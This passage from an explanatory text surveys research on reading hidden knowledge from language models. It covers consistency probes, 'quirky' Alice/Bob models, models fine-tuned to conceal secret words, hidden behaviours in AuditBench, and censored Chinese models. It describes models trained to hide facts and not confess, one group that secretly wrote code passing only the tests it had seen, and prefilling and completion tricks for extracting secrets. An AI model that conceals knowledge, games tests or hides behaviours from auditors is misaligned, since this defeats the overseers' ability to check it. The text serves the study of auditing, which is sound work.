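The score is a code length that replaces the Kolmogorov complexity of the labels given the activations. Anyone can compute it because the code uses one fixed training procedure. It is an upper bound on the complexity, up to a constant for the program that trains the probe and decodes the labels, so a long code does not rule out that a different probe could read the labels easily. A short code can be misleading if the labels are easy to predict from the input alone, so it must be compared with the code length for the raw input or an untrained network.

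### Searching without labels

People may not be able to label the examples that matter most, such as videos in which a photograph hides a theft. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues therefore looked for a direction in the activations that gives consistent values to a statement and its negation.

Their method runs the network twice on each question, once with the answer "yes" attached and once with "no". It subtracts the average activations of each version, so that a probe can't simply detect which word is attached. It then trains a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities p and q of being true, and minimises the average of

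(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from outputting one half every time. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the total is 0.01. If both are one half, it is 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 1.45.

This formula does not refer to truth. A consistent probe that gets every answer backwards scores just as well as one that gets every answer right, so researchers still need some labels to decide which end of the direction means "true". A probe can also satisfy the formula by tracking something other than truth. For example, a person who believes the diamond is safe will deny that it is gone, so a probe that simulated this person would be perfectly consistent. Only experiments can show which kind of probe the search tends to find.

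### Quirky language models

To test whether a method can read a network's knowledge, researchers need a network whose knowledge they can check. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In one set, the mistake was to place cities east of Greenwich in the northern hemisphere and cities west of it in the southern, so Sydney was in the north and New York in the south.

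The most demanding test trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. For Alice, the correct answer is the same as what the model is about to output, so a probe might learn to read either one, but only a probe that reads the correct answer works for Bob.

Mallen and colleagues measured the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, so guessing gets 0.5. Probes that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and probes trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best transferred probe scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, closing about 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores. It closed 89 per cent of the gap when the questions did not also become harder.

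| Probe | Training examples | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on both versions of each question | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Difference between the average activations for true and false | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 69% |
| Logistic regression on one version | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 68% |
| Consistency search | Alice's easy questions, with labels only to choose the direction's sign | 54% |
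| Consistency search | All questions, with labels only to choose the direction's sign | 15% |

Consistency search did worst in the setting it was designed for, where it can learn from questions that nobody can label. It was also fragile. When Mistral 7B received questions in a mixture of ten or more phrasings, the share that consistency search recovered after training on easy questions fell from 67 per cent to about zero. Its low scores came mostly from weak probes. It rarely ended up following Bob's answers, which is the failure one might fear from the simulated-person argument.

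Supervised probes sometimes followed the model's output, especially in later layers. They were accurate on Alice's questions there too, so their training results did not reveal the problem. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as in the best layer. The rule worked for these models, but there is no proof that it will work for others.

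They also tested ten million probes with random weights, using labels only to decide which direction meant "true". Fairly good scores were not unusual, so a modest score is weak evidence that a method has found anything. A good score also doesn't show what the model uses. Changing activations along the difference between the averages affected the models' answers far more than doing so along the direction found by logistic regression.

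These experiments are good evidence that a model's activations can contain the correct answer while it outputs a wrong one. They can't show whether the probe detects the truth or what Alice would say, because Alice is always right. A stricter test would have Alice make a few mistakes and check whether the probe repeats them.

### Secrets planted by fine-tuning

More recent experiments plant a specific fact in a model and train the model to conceal it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) begins with a model that gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word is not in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

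A larger study by the same group, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), compared three kinds of secret. One version of Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) learned a secret word, and another learned the user's gender. A version of Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) learned to follow an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing it. The researchers first confirmed that the models had these secrets by giving them tasks that required using the secrets. The models did about as well as ordinary models given the secret in the prompt, and far better than ordinary models without it.

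A smaller model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret. In the baseline test, it saw only a prompt and the model's reply. The most effective method was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Asking the model to continue the user's side of the conversation also worked well. When the prompts asked for the secret directly, these methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. All methods did badly on the secret word because training had suppressed that particular word. Asking for it in another language helped.

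Methods that read activations were less successful but usually beat the baseline. The logit lens translates a middle layer's activations into the words the network would predict if it stopped there. The sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that people can try to interpret. These methods gave the auditor almost no help when applied to the original models, which had no secret. The one exception was the encoded instruction, which the original Llama could already partly decode. Otherwise, the auditor's gains are unlikely to have come from the prompts or the tools.

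The methods could fail on direct questions because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without first retrieving it, in which case the secret isn't in the activations. Failure to read a fact on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

Planting a secret can also make it too easy to find. In an earlier draft of the study, the fine-tuning data for the word and gender models contained no unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret in general, and methods that read activations were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The final version mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples as secret ones.

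Karvonen and Chua (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. This is close to the reporter that the Alignment Research Center had in mind. The oracle could recover facts and tendencies that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that did not appear in the input text, although the oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Its answers are easier to use than a probe's scores, but a language model has knowledge of its own and might guess, so the comparison with a model that lacks the secret is even more important here. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that such a reader may develop blind spots for the information it is supposed to reveal.

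### When a search finds nothing

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often auditors miss something that is present. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. These behaviours are tendencies rather than facts, but finding them is a similar problem. The researchers taught some models the behaviour through example conversations and others through documents describing it, then trained each model in one of two ways not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the behaviour.

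The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a helper model write many passages for the target to continue outside the chat format, raised this to 58 per cent. Results depended heavily on how the models had been trained. The average across tools ranged from 51.3 per cent for the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, to 22.2 per cent for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. In that hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

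An auditor can use these figures to estimate how much a failed search lowers the probability that a model has a certain hidden behaviour. Suppose the auditor starts at 50 per cent, and the search never reports a behaviour that isn't there. If the search finds such behaviours 58 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability to about 30 per cent. If it finds them 22 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to about 44 per cent. Nobody knows which success rate applies to a new model. Repeating the search also helps less than one might hope, because a method that misses a behaviour once may miss it every time for the same reason.

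Some failures came from the investigator, not the tool. One group of models secretly wrote programs that passed only the tests they had seen. A sparse autoencoder surfaced features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text completion, the investigator never used it.

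The planted behaviour may also be missing. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the benchmark's smaller models, based on Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right.

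### Knowledge that nobody planted

Results on planted secrets would mean little if they did not extend to other secrets. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models often refuse to answer or make false statements, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have some of the knowledge.

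The study used 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts, which came from an uncensored model and passed a check by another model. Across ten ordinary replies to each question, the smaller of the two main models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave 26 per cent of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it gave 73 per cent. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the censored topics, so it could not have taught the model the additional facts, and the model must already have had them. This makes the result stronger positive evidence than a probe can give.

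The remaining 27 per cent are harder to interpret. The model may still be hiding some of these facts, but it may never have known others, because the list came from a different model.

Only some methods carried over from planted secrets. Writing the beginning of the reply helped the larger model, Qwen3-32B, but increased the number of false statements in the smaller one. Continuing the user's side of the conversation, which had worked very well on planted secrets, made both models less honest than by default. A brief test of sparse autoencoders found little. Two simple methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1: showing the model 16 truthful answers to other questions, and having it continue a text outside the chat format. Even unrelated example conversations helped, so these methods may work mainly by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model honest.

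Casademunt and colleagues also trained linear probes on 306 pairs of examples. In each pair, the model made the same statement, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probes detected false statements about censored topics fairly well, though the examples were unrelated to those topics. Asking the censored model to judge its own answer, as if another model had written it, worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model.

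Planted secrets therefore seem useful for testing whether a method can work at all, but less reliable for choosing the best method for a new model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, so knowledge that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find. Censored knowledge is closer to the ordinary case, but people wrote the texts the models learned it from, and researchers could check every answer. If the vault's predictor learned a new way to fool the camera, researchers would have no list of correct answers to compare with the reporter's, and there might be no human words for what it had learned. The closest evidence would come from experiments like the one with Alice and Bob, in which probes trained on easy questions still worked fairly well on harder ones.
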